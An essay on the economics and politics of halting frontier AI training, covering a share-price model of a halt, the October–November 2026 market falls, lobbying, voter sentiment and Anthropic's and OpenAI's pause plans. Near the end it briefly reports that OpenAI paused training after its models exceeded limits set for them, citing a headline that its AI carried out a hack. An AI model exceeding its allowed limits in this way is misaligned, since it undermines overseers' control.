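Shareholders would start selling before anyone knew whether the freed machines could be used for other work. Peter McCluskey estimated in May 2026 that an international halt would cut the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, by 27.8%. A fall that large would probably slow the economy for a while. It would become a financial crisis only if borrowers also defaulted and lenders stopped lending to everyone else.

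### McCluskey's model

McCluskey built the model partly to protect his own investments. He assumes that by the end of 2027, job losses and alarming accidents have convinced governments that AI is a little more dangerous than nuclear arms. An international agency then restricts large data centers for two years from the start of 2028, with a threshold set at roughly the level of the best AI released in 2026. The effects follow in four steps:

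1. Spending on training falls by 90%. Computing gets cheaper, so customers buy more inference, which makes up for part of the loss.
2. AI capabilities improve at a fifth of their previous speed. Regulators can't perfectly separate dangerous research from harmless work, so other high-performance computing slows by 15%.
3. Training resumes in 2030 under moderate regulation, and capabilities then improve half as fast as they would have without any.
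4. Investors pay less for shares because they expect slower growth. For a short time they sell too much, out of fear and because lenders demand more cash from people who borrowed to buy shares (a margin call).

He also expects interest rates of about 7% in 2029 with the halt and 11% without it. Lower rates would support the shares of companies that have little to do with AI.

| Sector | Value before the halt, $ trillions | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
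|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | 8 | 56.2% | 49.5% |
| Hyperscalers | 22 | 34.1% | 23.8% |
| Frontier developers | 3 | 68.9% | 63.9% |
| AI applications | 4 | 43.6% | 34.1% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | 35 | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| Total | 72 | 27.8% | 17.6% |

The immediate loss is $20.0 trillion, and $12.7 trillion of it remains after a year. More than half of the recovery comes from companies outside AI, whose shares return almost to their old value once the panic ends. The total includes frontier developers as part of the index, although OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. Without the developers, the immediate fall would be 26%.

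McCluskey then changed one assumption at a time to see how much each one matters:

| Assumption | Range | Immediate fall in the S&P 500 | Immediate fall in hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's importance to economic growth | Low to high | 22.5–31.8% | 26.8–40.4% |
| Share of AI's near-term value that needs new training runs | Low to high | 22.2–31.2% | 26.3–38.9% |
| Speed of progress after the halt, compared with no regulation | 75% to 30% | 24.5–30.3% | 29.5–37.7% |
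| Yearly growth in available computing | 40% to 80% | 24.1–30.8% | 29.0–38.4% |
| Length of the halt | 1 to 4 years | 27.5–29.6% | 33.7–36.7% |
| Number of easy tasks left for AI to take over | Low to high | 27.1–28.4% | 33.2–34.9% |

When he set the first two assumptions low together, the S&P 500 fell 18.9%. With both high, it fell 35.9%.

### Why the length of the halt hardly matters in the model

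Ending the halt after one year instead of two would reduce the fall in share prices by only 0.3 percentage points, or about $0.2 trillion. Looser rules afterward that let capabilities improve at 75% of the unregulated speed, instead of 50%, would reduce it by 3.3 points, or about $2.4 trillion.

McCluskey's revenue projections offer a possible reason: AI revenue falls 2% in 2028 but grows 33% in 2029, while the halt is still in force. In 2030, after the halt ends, revenue grows 38%, compared with 58% if there had been no halt. The second year of the halt therefore costs AI companies little more than later regulation would have cost them anyway.

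An early end would be worth much more if it convinced investors that no regulation would follow. If revenue grew at the no-halt rate from 2029 onward, it would reach about $120 trillion in 2040 instead of the $26 trillion McCluskey projects. Shareholders would therefore have more reason to fight over the rules that follow a halt than over its end date. The end date matters more to lenders and heavily indebted companies. It matters a great deal to a neocloud with a large repayment due in 18 months whether the halt lasts one year or two, and a model of share prices doesn't capture that.

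### Reasons to doubt the size of the fall

The estimate depends on very fast growth in the distant future. In McCluskey's no-halt scenario, the economy is growing 30% a year by 2040 and AI revenue reaches $200 trillion, nearly seven times today's American economy. He presents this growth path mainly as what investors would believe in 2028. Before discounting, about 70% of the revenue lost to the halt would have arrived between 2038 and 2040, and 0.3% during the two years of the halt itself. No sensitivity table directly covers the case in which investors expect ordinary growth.

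The model also outputs an "implied" loss of $839 trillion for AI companies, which can't be right because McCluskey values those companies at $37 trillion before the halt, and shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. The figure is exactly 7.5 times the model's present value for lost revenue, $112 trillion, so the program may have applied a price-to-sales ratio to a total that already covers many years. The $20 trillion loss can't come directly from this figure, but the error makes it harder to trust the link between the revenue projections and the share prices.

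One commenter objected that the model seems to confuse the market with the economy. The commenter argued that investors who sell AI shares usually buy something else, and that over time companies and workers also move to other activities. On this view, the lasting harm from a halt is the loss of the productivity that the missing AI models would have added. Another reader thought two years was too short to be interesting and wanted estimates for a halt of several decades. McCluskey replied that he expects any real halt and its end to be "messy compromises."

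His estimate is best read as a rough guide to what investors with very high hopes for AI would lose. It assumes that share prices before the halt are not a bubble. If they were, some of the fall would eventually happen even without a halt.

### How much growth depends on AI spending

Goldman Sachs expects American AI investment of about $600 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. That is about 2% of GDP and 10% of business investment in buildings, equipment and software. Parekh gives a higher figure, 3.6% of GDP, compared with peaks of 2.2% for the railroads and 1.1% for the internet and telecom boom. The two AI figures presumably cover different kinds of spending or different years. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, describes AI investment as a substantial share of economic growth.

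These gross figures overstate what the American economy would lose because they include spending on imports. When a company imports a $1 million server, statisticians add $1 million to investment and subtract $1 million for the import, so the purchase adds nothing to GDP. Hardware made up about 68% of the cost of the one-gigawatt campus described earlier. If that share holds for all AI investment and three-quarters of the hardware comes from abroad (a guess), about $306 billion of the $600 billion is spent on imports. The remaining $294 billion is about 1% of GDP.

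Growth depends on the change in spending from one year to the next, so AI investment that stayed at $600 billion for a second year would add nothing to growth that year. A ban on frontier research could remove almost half of the planned expansion in computing. If that halved AI investment, GDP would be about 1% lower before subtracting imports and about 0.5% lower after. Countries that make the hardware would bear most of the difference. An Oxford Economics analyst told Pesek (2026), in *Asia rescues markets, Trump rescues Jensen Huang*, that AI demand is supporting manufacturing and exports across Asia.

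Falling share prices could hurt the economy more than the lost construction. Axios points out that AI-heavy companies have added to the wealth of rich Americans, who do an outsized share of the country's spending. If shareholders cut their yearly spending by 2 cents for every dollar they lost, a $20 trillion fall in share values would reduce spending by $400 billion, or about 1.3% of today's US GDP. The effect on the United States would be smaller because foreigners own some of the shares and prices might partly recover within a year.

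A halt would also relieve some pressure on the economy. Ma (2026) reports in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* that Oxford Economics expects a slower build-out to lower inflation by reducing demand for chips, and to bring down long-term interest rates. In early December, investors expected the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to raise interest rates to control inflation. If a halt slowed the economy then, the Federal Reserve could raise rates less or not at all.

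The longer-run cost depends on how much the next models would have added to other companies' output. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argued in October that AI had so far brought no financial payoff to large American companies outside the technology giants, as Ma reports in *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case* (2026). If he is right, delaying the next model would do little harm to most of the economy for a while, but businesses also might not buy enough inference to use all the machines freed from training.

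### The credit squeeze of October 2026

Lenders and shareholders pulled back from AI in autumn 2026 without any lasting halt, so that period shows how markets and governments behave when AI investments lose value. Lenders pulled back first. Companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June but only $23 billion in September, according to Parekh.

CoreWeave's shares lost more than 30% of their value in October. The price of insuring $100 of its debt against default rose to $11.45 a year, Ma reports. Investors worried that CoreWeave leases its data centers for 15 years or more but rents out their computing power for shorter periods. SB Energy, a SoftBank company that needs $174 billion of capital and has no finished data center, put its share offering on hold. Parekh also lists Oracle, which is building data centers for OpenAI, among the companies that found credit tighter.

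Stronger companies paid more but could still borrow. Insuring Meta's debt cost a record $1.15 per $100, about a tenth of the price for CoreWeave's debt. Alphabet's shares fell about 12% on October 29, their worst day ever, after its cash flow became more negative. Yet in the same period, Ma notes, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds and SpaceX raised $40 billion of debt. So lenders were still funding AI companies, but selectively.

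### The share-price fall of November 2026

The technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 10% in the week ending November 20, and its member companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value (Croucher, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, 2026). It was the worst week since March 2020 for the Nasdaq 100, which tracks the exchange's largest non-financial companies (IANS, *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears*, 2026), and the worst since April 2025 for the broader Nasdaq Composite (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens*, 2026). Nvidia lost more than 40% of its value between October 6 and November 20.

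Much of the fall came from Nvidia's own troubles. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on November 12 over a personal scandal involving a suspected Chinese asset, and American regulators were examining its accounts. Croucher argues that one company's troubles can't explain the whole fall. He also points to high interest rates and to Anthropic's share offering, which tested how much investors would pay for AI companies. Other explanations included the Democrats' election victory and the backlash against data centers. Croucher does not list OpenAI's training pauses as a cause.

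AI shares can fall steeply while sales are booming, as they did when Nvidia had just reported that its revenue had doubled. A halt would give investors a more direct reason to sell.

The board reinstated Huang on Monday, November 23. Nvidia's shares rose 32% that day and the S&P 500 rose 4.7%, Pesek reports. AI shares were falling again by Wednesday despite a strong economy, according to Bomey's *The economy is hot, but stocks are not* (2026). But by December 2 the Nasdaq Composite was 9% above its November 20 close, according to index levels in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026), and had recovered most of the week's loss.

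On December 4, the Nasdaq dropped another 2.4%. OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below its internal target, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026).

These weeks give some support to the reader who said that investors move their money elsewhere. On December 2, investors were selling technology shares and buying health care. On December 4, more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell even though the index lost about 1.5%, as Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports. During the panic itself, though, ten of the index's 11 sectors lost value on November 20. McCluskey's model has the same pattern, with companies outside AI falling 12% at first and then recovering nearly all of it.

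Nvidia's rebound is some evidence against his finding that an early end would recover little, because investors quickly bought back in when the bad news was reversed. But Huang's return restored the situation they had priced in before he left, while after a halt they might still face years of regulation.

### How governments responded

Governments acted within days. Taiwan banned short selling, a way to bet that shares will fall, and used a $15 billion state fund to buy shares. South Korea set up its own fund and made it easier for companies to buy back their shares. In China, state-backed funds bought record amounts, and the exchanges let investors borrow more, according to Pesek.

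President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to bring Huang back. "I convinced 'em," he said (Peck, *It's still Trump's stock market*, 2026). He later claimed to have averted a "market collapse" (Casiano and Sorace, *Trump says he averted 'market collapse' by pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang*, 2026).

These responses show that governments care about AI share prices and will intervene quickly to support them. None of these governments had to change its AI policy to do so, and Taiwan, South Korea and China could use the same tools during a halt. Trump has also reversed some of his own policies after markets fell, including his 2025 tariffs, as Peck recalls. A president who had ordered a halt alone could cancel it just as quickly. The tariffs are a closer comparison than Huang's job because the tariffs themselves had caused the fall.

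### When a fall in shares becomes a credit crisis

A fall in share prices makes shareholders poorer, but it doesn't by itself force anyone to pay anything. Debt, however, has to be repaid on fixed dates. If a borrower can't pay, its lender may be unable to pay its own creditors, and frightened lenders may then refuse to lend even to healthy businesses.

A fall in prices can force investors who have borrowed to sell. Suppose a fund buys $100 million of data center bonds with $20 million of its own money and $80 million of borrowed money. If the bonds lose 10% of their value, the fund's own stake shrinks to $10 million. If its lender requires that stake to be at least 20% of the bonds' value, the fund can hold only $50 million of bonds and has to sell $40 million. Those sales push prices down further and may force other funds to sell too.

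Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund has said this kind of borrowing worries him most because both AI companies and their investors have done it, according to ChannelNews' *AI boom sparks warning from top economists as financial risks mount*.

In November, the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area, compared the rapid move toward debt with the dot-com and subprime bubbles (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). The ECB counted more than $4 trillion of commitments that big technology companies don't yet show as debt. If earnings disappointed, much of this would gradually appear on their balance sheets as leases began, and their credit ratings could fall. The damage would spread over years, unlike in 2007, when Citigroup took $49 billion of assets from its off-balance-sheet vehicles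 back onto its books at once.

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) concludes that euro-area banks would not lose much directly from a fall in AI assets, but that they have strong links with investment funds and other non-banks that might lose a lot. *Financing the AI boom*, written in January, called the risks to financial stability moderate. ECB economists were more pessimistic in a blog post, warning that a sharp fall could freeze the euro area's financial markets, according to Central Banking's *Europe's stability at risk if AI bubble bursts*.

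Pension funds and insurers supply much of the money for AI data centers, and their savers can't all withdraw it overnight as bank depositors can. Slok (2026) argues in a paper for an ECB conference that this makes a sudden run on lenders less likely. His employer, Apollo, makes such loans, so he has an interest in the argument. His reasoning about runs is sound, but these lenders can still lose their money, only more slowly.

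The telecom bust is the closest precedent for large losses without a banking collapse. In the late 1990s, companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable ahead of demand, and many went bankrupt when that demand didn't arrive in time. The Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, but the American recession of 2001 was short and mild, and the banking system survived. As Croucher notes, demand later caught up and the cables came into use, although many of the companies that built them were gone.

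The telecom precedent is less comforting for two reasons. AI investment is a larger share of the economy, about three times telecom's share at its peak by the figures in Parekh. AI chips also lose most of their value in a few years, whereas unused fiber stays usable for decades.

A short halt would probably cause large share-price losses but few defaults, except among the weakest neoclouds. The risk of a credit crisis would grow the longer the halt lasted, as developers faced larger computing bills without the revenue growth they had counted on. In autumn 2026, AI companies' customers were still paying and sales were still rising, so that period is no guide to how lenders would behave if a large tenant stopped paying rent.

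### Would a crash before a halt weaken the pressure?

If AI shares had already crashed for other reasons, a halt would destroy less wealth. In McCluskey's model, AI companies worth $37 trillion lose $15.8 trillion, or about 43%. If an earlier crash had already cut their value by 40%, to $22.2 trillion, the same percentage fall would destroy $9.5 trillion. The percentage would probably be smaller too, because investors would no longer expect such rapid growth. Companies would also have canceled many of their planned data centers, so fewer new machines would arrive during the halt and sit idle.

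A crash would also raise borrowing costs and leave companies with less cash to survive a halt. In the earlier example of a one-gigawatt campus, the work permitted during a halt just covered the debt payments at 8% interest but fell $1.8 billion a year short at 15%. An owner that had to refinance after a crash could already be paying 15% when the halt began. It would lose less in total than at the height of the boom, but it might need training to resume within months.

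The pressure to end the halt early would ease once bankruptcies were complete. New owners who had bought the machines cheaply could pay their debts from inference revenue alone, and the old shareholders would have no investment left to save. The bankruptcies could take years, and chips would keep losing value in the meantime.

The falls of October and November 2026 didn't go nearly that far. Share prices have recovered much of the loss, and most of the debt is still outstanding. If a halt began now, the weaker neoclouds would already be short of credit, and shareholders in the largest companies would still have trillions of dollars to lose.

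## Who would press for an early end, and who would resist?

Chipmakers, specialist AI cloud companies and their lenders would have the clearest financial reason to end a halt early. Leading AI developers would be divided, because they would avoid an expensive race if the halt bound all their rivals but lose customers if they halted alone. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, so politicians who kept a halt in place would start with public support.

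### Pressure inside a company

When a company halts alone, its managers can resume training whenever they like. They usually own shares, as do many of their employees, so they lose money if the share price falls. Ortutay and Condon (2026) wrote in *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public* that Anthropic's share offering could make Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, billions of dollars richer.

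Outside shareholders would struggle to end a halt at Anthropic by voting. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. The directors must also weigh shareholders' financial interests against Anthropic's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Shareholders with a large enough stake could sue over that balance, but Delaware law gives directors wide discretion.

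Investors can still apply pressure without votes. A falling share price makes it harder to raise money and to keep employees who are paid largely in shares. Anthropic is well protected from this for now because it raised $26 billion in a private placement on top of its public offering, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Investors who dislike a halt can sell their shares to someone else, but they can't take that money back. They would have more influence a few years later, when Anthropic's computing bills had grown and it needed new funds. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the people who can pause a release would keep that authority after a missed revenue target.

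Employees can act faster than shareholders. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and the board reinstated Altman within five days. Many of the employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The dispute wasn't about a halt, and loyalty to Altman probably mattered as well as money, but it showed how quickly staff can reverse a board's decision. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

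Employees who own shares don't all oppose slowing down. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier," a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. But signing required little sacrifice, because the statement didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause," only the option of one.

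Some investors might also prefer a halt over the risk of an accident. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Shareholders would bear the uninsured loss, which could exceed what a delay would cost them.

No leading developer has yet halted all frontier training for long, so some people have used fiction to imagine what would happen. In April 2026, a writer on an online forum published a fictional news story in which Anthropic stops training new models because its safety methods no longer work well enough. The company loses an estimated $150 billion to $250 billion in value within days. Some employees apply for jobs at rivals and others accept the loss. Five governments quickly call for emergency negotiations, a response that several readers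 found implausible.

One reader sketched another version, in which Anthropic discovers the problem while two months ahead of its rivals and loses "perhaps $2 billion" of its valuation a day. Its researchers try one repair after another. After about a month, almost everyone wants to fix up and release a version of the model whose safety tests were inconclusive.

The $2 billion a day is a guess with no data behind it. At that rate, a two-month halt would cost $120 billion, or 8% of the $1.5 trillion valuation at which Anthropic later sold shares. The scenario is more useful for showing how a halt might end. Managers under financial pressure could accept weaker evidence that they had fixed the problem, without having to admit that they were putting money first.

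### Would past spending bias the decision?

Managers could have good financial reasons to resume training even if they ignored sunk costs, as in the example of the half-built factory. If past spending also biased their judgment, they would press harder to resume.

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive splitting research money between two divisions of a company. Some students chose which division would receive the first $10 million, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. They then saw how that division had performed and split another $20 million between the two. Students whose own choice had gone badly gave the same division about $13 million on average. The other groups gave the previously chosen division between $8 million and $10 million. Staw concluded that people who feel responsible for a failing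 decision invest more in it to justify themselves, a pattern researchers now call escalation of commitment.

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested whether people use something more when they have paid more for it. They sold season tickets to a university theater for $15, but gave some buyers, chosen at random, a discount of $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, buyers who paid full price used about 4.1 tickets on average, compared with 3.3 in each discounted group. The gap largely disappeared in the second half.

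Arkes and Blumer also asked people to imagine running a company that had spent 90% of a $10 million budget on a new plane when a rival launched a better one. Of 48 people, 41 chose to spend the remaining $1 million. When the same decision was described without any earlier spending, only 10 of 60 did.

Later studies suggest that the bias is real but often modest. The Many Labs project (2014) asked more than 6,000 people to imagine having a ticket to a football game in bad weather. People were slightly more willing to go if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free. Donald Conlon and Howard Garland (1993) separately varied the money spent on a project and how close it was to completion, and found that closeness mattered more. That may explain part of the plane result.

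Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that they recognized and wrote off more bad loans after senior managers left. Managers may have been reluctant to admit that loans they had approved had gone bad.

An AI developer's board would be most at risk of this bias if the same executives had signed the computing contracts and many of the data centers were nearly finished. But the managers who have sunk the most money often work at other companies. Anthropic's suppliers, for example, have paid for nearly all of its machines, and their managers don't decide when Anthropic halts or resumes training.

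Escalation of commitment could lead a government either to end a halt early or to prolong it. A president who had championed new data centers might want to rescue them, while one who had ordered the halt could keep it going longer to avoid the embarrassment of admitting it had been unnecessary. A successor would have less reason to defend either decision.

### Why a shared halt divides the industry

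*AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* describes an example Amodei has used to explain why AI companies lose money. A company spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. The model is profitable, but in 2024 the company also spends $1 billion training its successor. Before other costs, it reports a loss of $800 million that year.

If a halt bound every developer, the company could avoid spending the $1 billion and report a $200 million profit in 2024. It could keep selling the model afterward because no better one would replace it. If the company halted alone, it would save the same $1 billion but soon lose customers to rivals with better models.

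OpenAI's finances are similar. It expected to spend about $30 billion on research computing in 2026 and $121 billion in 2028, according to Wall Street Journal figures relayed by Claw Times. Without the research computing, it could have made a small operating profit in 2026. A halt would save it less if its contracts require it to pay for computing it doesn't use.

Profits during a shared halt might also be smaller than Amodei's example suggests, because developers with spare machines would compete on price. *unit economics vs the singularity* gives two more reasons to expect price competition if progress slows. Customers can switch models easily, and rivals can train on one another's outputs.

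Even if a halt raised a developer's profits, its shareholders could lose money. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation was about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so investors were paying mostly for future growth. In McCluskey's model, a halt that binds everyone cuts the value of frontier developers by more than two-thirds. A chief executive might welcome relief from the race while shareholders demanded that the race continue.

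| Business | If one developer halts alone | If all developers halt |
|---|---|---|
| A leading developer | Loses customers if it is the one halting | Keeps its lead and saves on research, but grows more slowly |
| A developer that is behind | Gains a chance to catch up | Can't catch up by training a better model |
| Chipmakers | Sell to the other developers | Lose many orders |
| Neoclouds and their lenders | Lose little unless the halting developer is their tenant | Face lower rents and more defaults |
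| Companies that buy AI | Switch to another supplier | Pay less for existing models and wait longer for better ones |

When only one company halts, its rivals gain and have no reason to help end the halt. Chipmakers, neoclouds and lagging developers would have reason to oppose a halt that bound everyone, but the leading developers might not join them. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a multibillion-dollar race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch.

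### Anthropic's proposal to slow down together

Anthropic has made the clearest public distinction between slowing alone and slowing with its rivals. In June 2026, it called for the world to have the option of a pause. According to Lawfare, it wrote that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out a plan that September with three steps:

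1. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training, and that a coordinated version could work "without sacrificing commercial advantage."

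Anthropic kept to this approach in the prospectus it filed the following month. In Mowshowitz's reading, it told investors it would accept the evaluators on its own, but any further slowing had to include the whole industry. It also told them it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said the filing left the company "wiggle room" on its mission.

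In November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but he proposed legal speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. He also said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. The company has since postponed training its next model by two months, so it will accept at least a short delay on its own.

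*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Anthropic removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy in February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion. The timing doesn't prove that investors asked for the change. Anthropic now presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which fits its view that a company acting alone gives up too much and achieves too little.

TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* reports that some industry figures and White House officials have accused Anthropic of using safety to hold back its commercial rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was already winning the AI race when it called for a slowdown.

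A leading company would gain from freezing everyone's position, so it is reasonable to suspect its motives for supporting a halt. But rivals have also shown interest in slowing down. Altman said pacing was "in everyone's interest," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Karpf reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's September plan. In June, a skeptic quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* had said Musk "would never slow down." If the leading companies profited from a shared halt, they would have less reason to lobby against it.

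AI companies may be unable to arrange a halt privately, because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination would need government support. Once officials were involved, companies that expected to lose from a halt could lobby them too.

### Lobbying and campaign money

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few companies can often organize better than millions of citizens. If a group wins a change in the law, every member benefits, including those who did nothing. Each member therefore has a reason to let others do the work, especially in a large group where one person's effort makes little difference.

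Suppose that ending a halt would be worth $2 billion each to five companies and would cost 100 million households $150 each. The households would lose $15 billion and the companies would gain only $10 billion. But if $10 million of lobbying raised the chance of ending the halt by one percentage point, it would be worth $20 million to any one of the companies. Preventing the same change would be worth $1.50 to a household. (All these figures are invented.)

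Olson's evidence came mostly from the histories of organizations. Labor unions often relied on compulsory membership, and farm and medical associations attracted members with services such as insurance and journals. He also cited a study of committees in which the groups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that didn't averaged 14. This evidence helps explain who organizes but doesn't show that organized groups get what they want.

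In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the side with more money was only slightly more likely to win. The most common result was no change. That tendency toward no change would help a company trying to prevent a halt, but it would help the halt's supporters once the halt was law.

Chipmakers, hyperscalers and large lenders fit Olson's description of a small group with much to lose. In public, they could appeal to many officials' fear of falling behind China, which would be a stronger argument than their own losses. But the AI industry's political money goes to both sides. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which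 supports candidates who favor safeguards.

The industry has lost some important fights. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation, which many technology companies had supported. In 2026, the Trump administration's export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two of its best models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Nolan reported in July. Both companies faced these restrictions despite having commitments worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But the restrictions were brief, and chip owners could keep running other models.

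Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) reports that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November 2026 midterm elections, while pro-safety groups did well. It also judges that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. So although the industry's spending didn't bring it success, the results don't show that voters punished candidates for taking its money.

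### Voters, data centers and jobs

In October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Most supporters of each party said too fast. The question wasn't about a halt, and people might answer differently after a steep fall in share prices.

Opposition to data centers is more organized. On November 3, voters in 10 states sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

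Olson's theory helps explain why these campaigns succeeded. A data center's noise and water use fall on a small number of neighbors, who have a strong reason to organize, whereas the benefit of avoiding an AI disaster is spread across everyone. Voting also takes far less time and money than lobbying, so elections give large groups influence they would otherwise lack.

Politicians have noticed the backlash against data centers. Axios reports that Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, welcomed data centers but then imposed strict requirements on their developers. In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate for governor attacked his opponent for suggesting that the state could become a hub for AI data centers. Meta responded to the backlash with a $1 billion fund for teachers, police and fire departments in communities where it builds.

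Neighbors of planned data centers might defend a halt because it would remove much of the reason to build them. Neighbors of existing data centers would notice less difference, since those centers could keep using electricity for inference. Construction workers and towns expecting new tax revenue would have reason to oppose the halt.

Many people also fear for their jobs. In a Pew poll that Axios cites, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Among adults under 30 the figure was 55%, mainly because of worries about jobs. A halt would delay models that could replace more workers, but it could also make existing models cheaper as owners moved research machines to inference. If companies used those cheaper models to cut jobs during the halt, voters might demand tighter limits on AI and would be unlikely to demand that frontier training resume.

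Some of the same voters own AI shares. Axios estimated in July that about 40% of the stock market was tied to AI and that those shares made up a record one-third of American wealth. Rich households own most of the country's stock, so a large fall in prices would anger wealthy donors more than the typical voter. It could also hurt people close to retirement, who would be more sympathetic examples for opponents of the halt than bankrupt neoclouds.

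### Growth, taxes and military rivalry under a treaty

A government bound by a treaty would have its own financial reasons to leave. Slower growth would reduce its tax revenue, and a fall in share prices could do so within a year. After the dot-com crash, Californians' reported capital gains fell by more than half between 2000 and 2001, which helped push the state into a budget crisis. Public pension funds would also lose money, but taxpayers would feel those losses later, because the funds usually spread investment losses over several years when they calculate what governments must pay in.

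American and Chinese investors would have unequal influence. American shareholders and lenders can fund candidates and argue their case in public, while Chinese companies have to persuade a government that doesn't face competitive elections. Chinese companies would also have a different complaint, that a treaty freezing AI at its current level could leave them behind American developers. Beijing might want the treaty to end for that reason even if idle data centers cost it little.

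Military rivalry could keep a treaty in force or end it. If the United States and China could each verify that the other was complying, a government that left would also free its rival to resume training. American investors would then have to persuade Washington that faster progress at home was worth faster progress in China. But if American officials suspected China of cheating, staying would look dangerous, and the United States could restart quickly because it has so much computing power.

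Defense officials might press for an exemption instead of an end to the treaty. The Trump administration has shown how much it values military access to AI. Nolan reports that in February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. An exemption for military research would put some idle machines back to work, but it would also give the other government a reason to doubt the treaty. Owners of the remaining machines could then argue for withdrawal on national security grounds, without mentioning their losses.

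## Did earlier halts on expensive activities end early because of the cost?

Pressure from owners probably helped weaken the 2010 American ban on deepwater drilling and Germany's exit from nuclear power, two of the five halts described here. The owners gained little from it. Oil companies waited more than four months after the drilling ban ended for their first new permit, and German utilities lost their extra years of operation three months after winning them. There is no good evidence that idle capital ended the other three halts early.

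### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI halted some of its training twice in 2026 after its models went beyond the limits it had set for them.

On August 18, OpenAI announced the first pause, two weeks without reinforcement learning on its newest models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that work on customer products and other research continued. OpenAI's safety policy had committed it to pausing development once a model reached the "Critical" level of risk, and it thought its new model, Astra, might have reached that level.

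OpenAI never gave a planned length for this pause. It didn't answer questions about when the slowdown had begun or when training would return to its normal pace, according to NEXTA's *OpenAI slows down training after its AI carried out hack*, so outsiders can't tell whether training resumed earlier than OpenAI had first planned.

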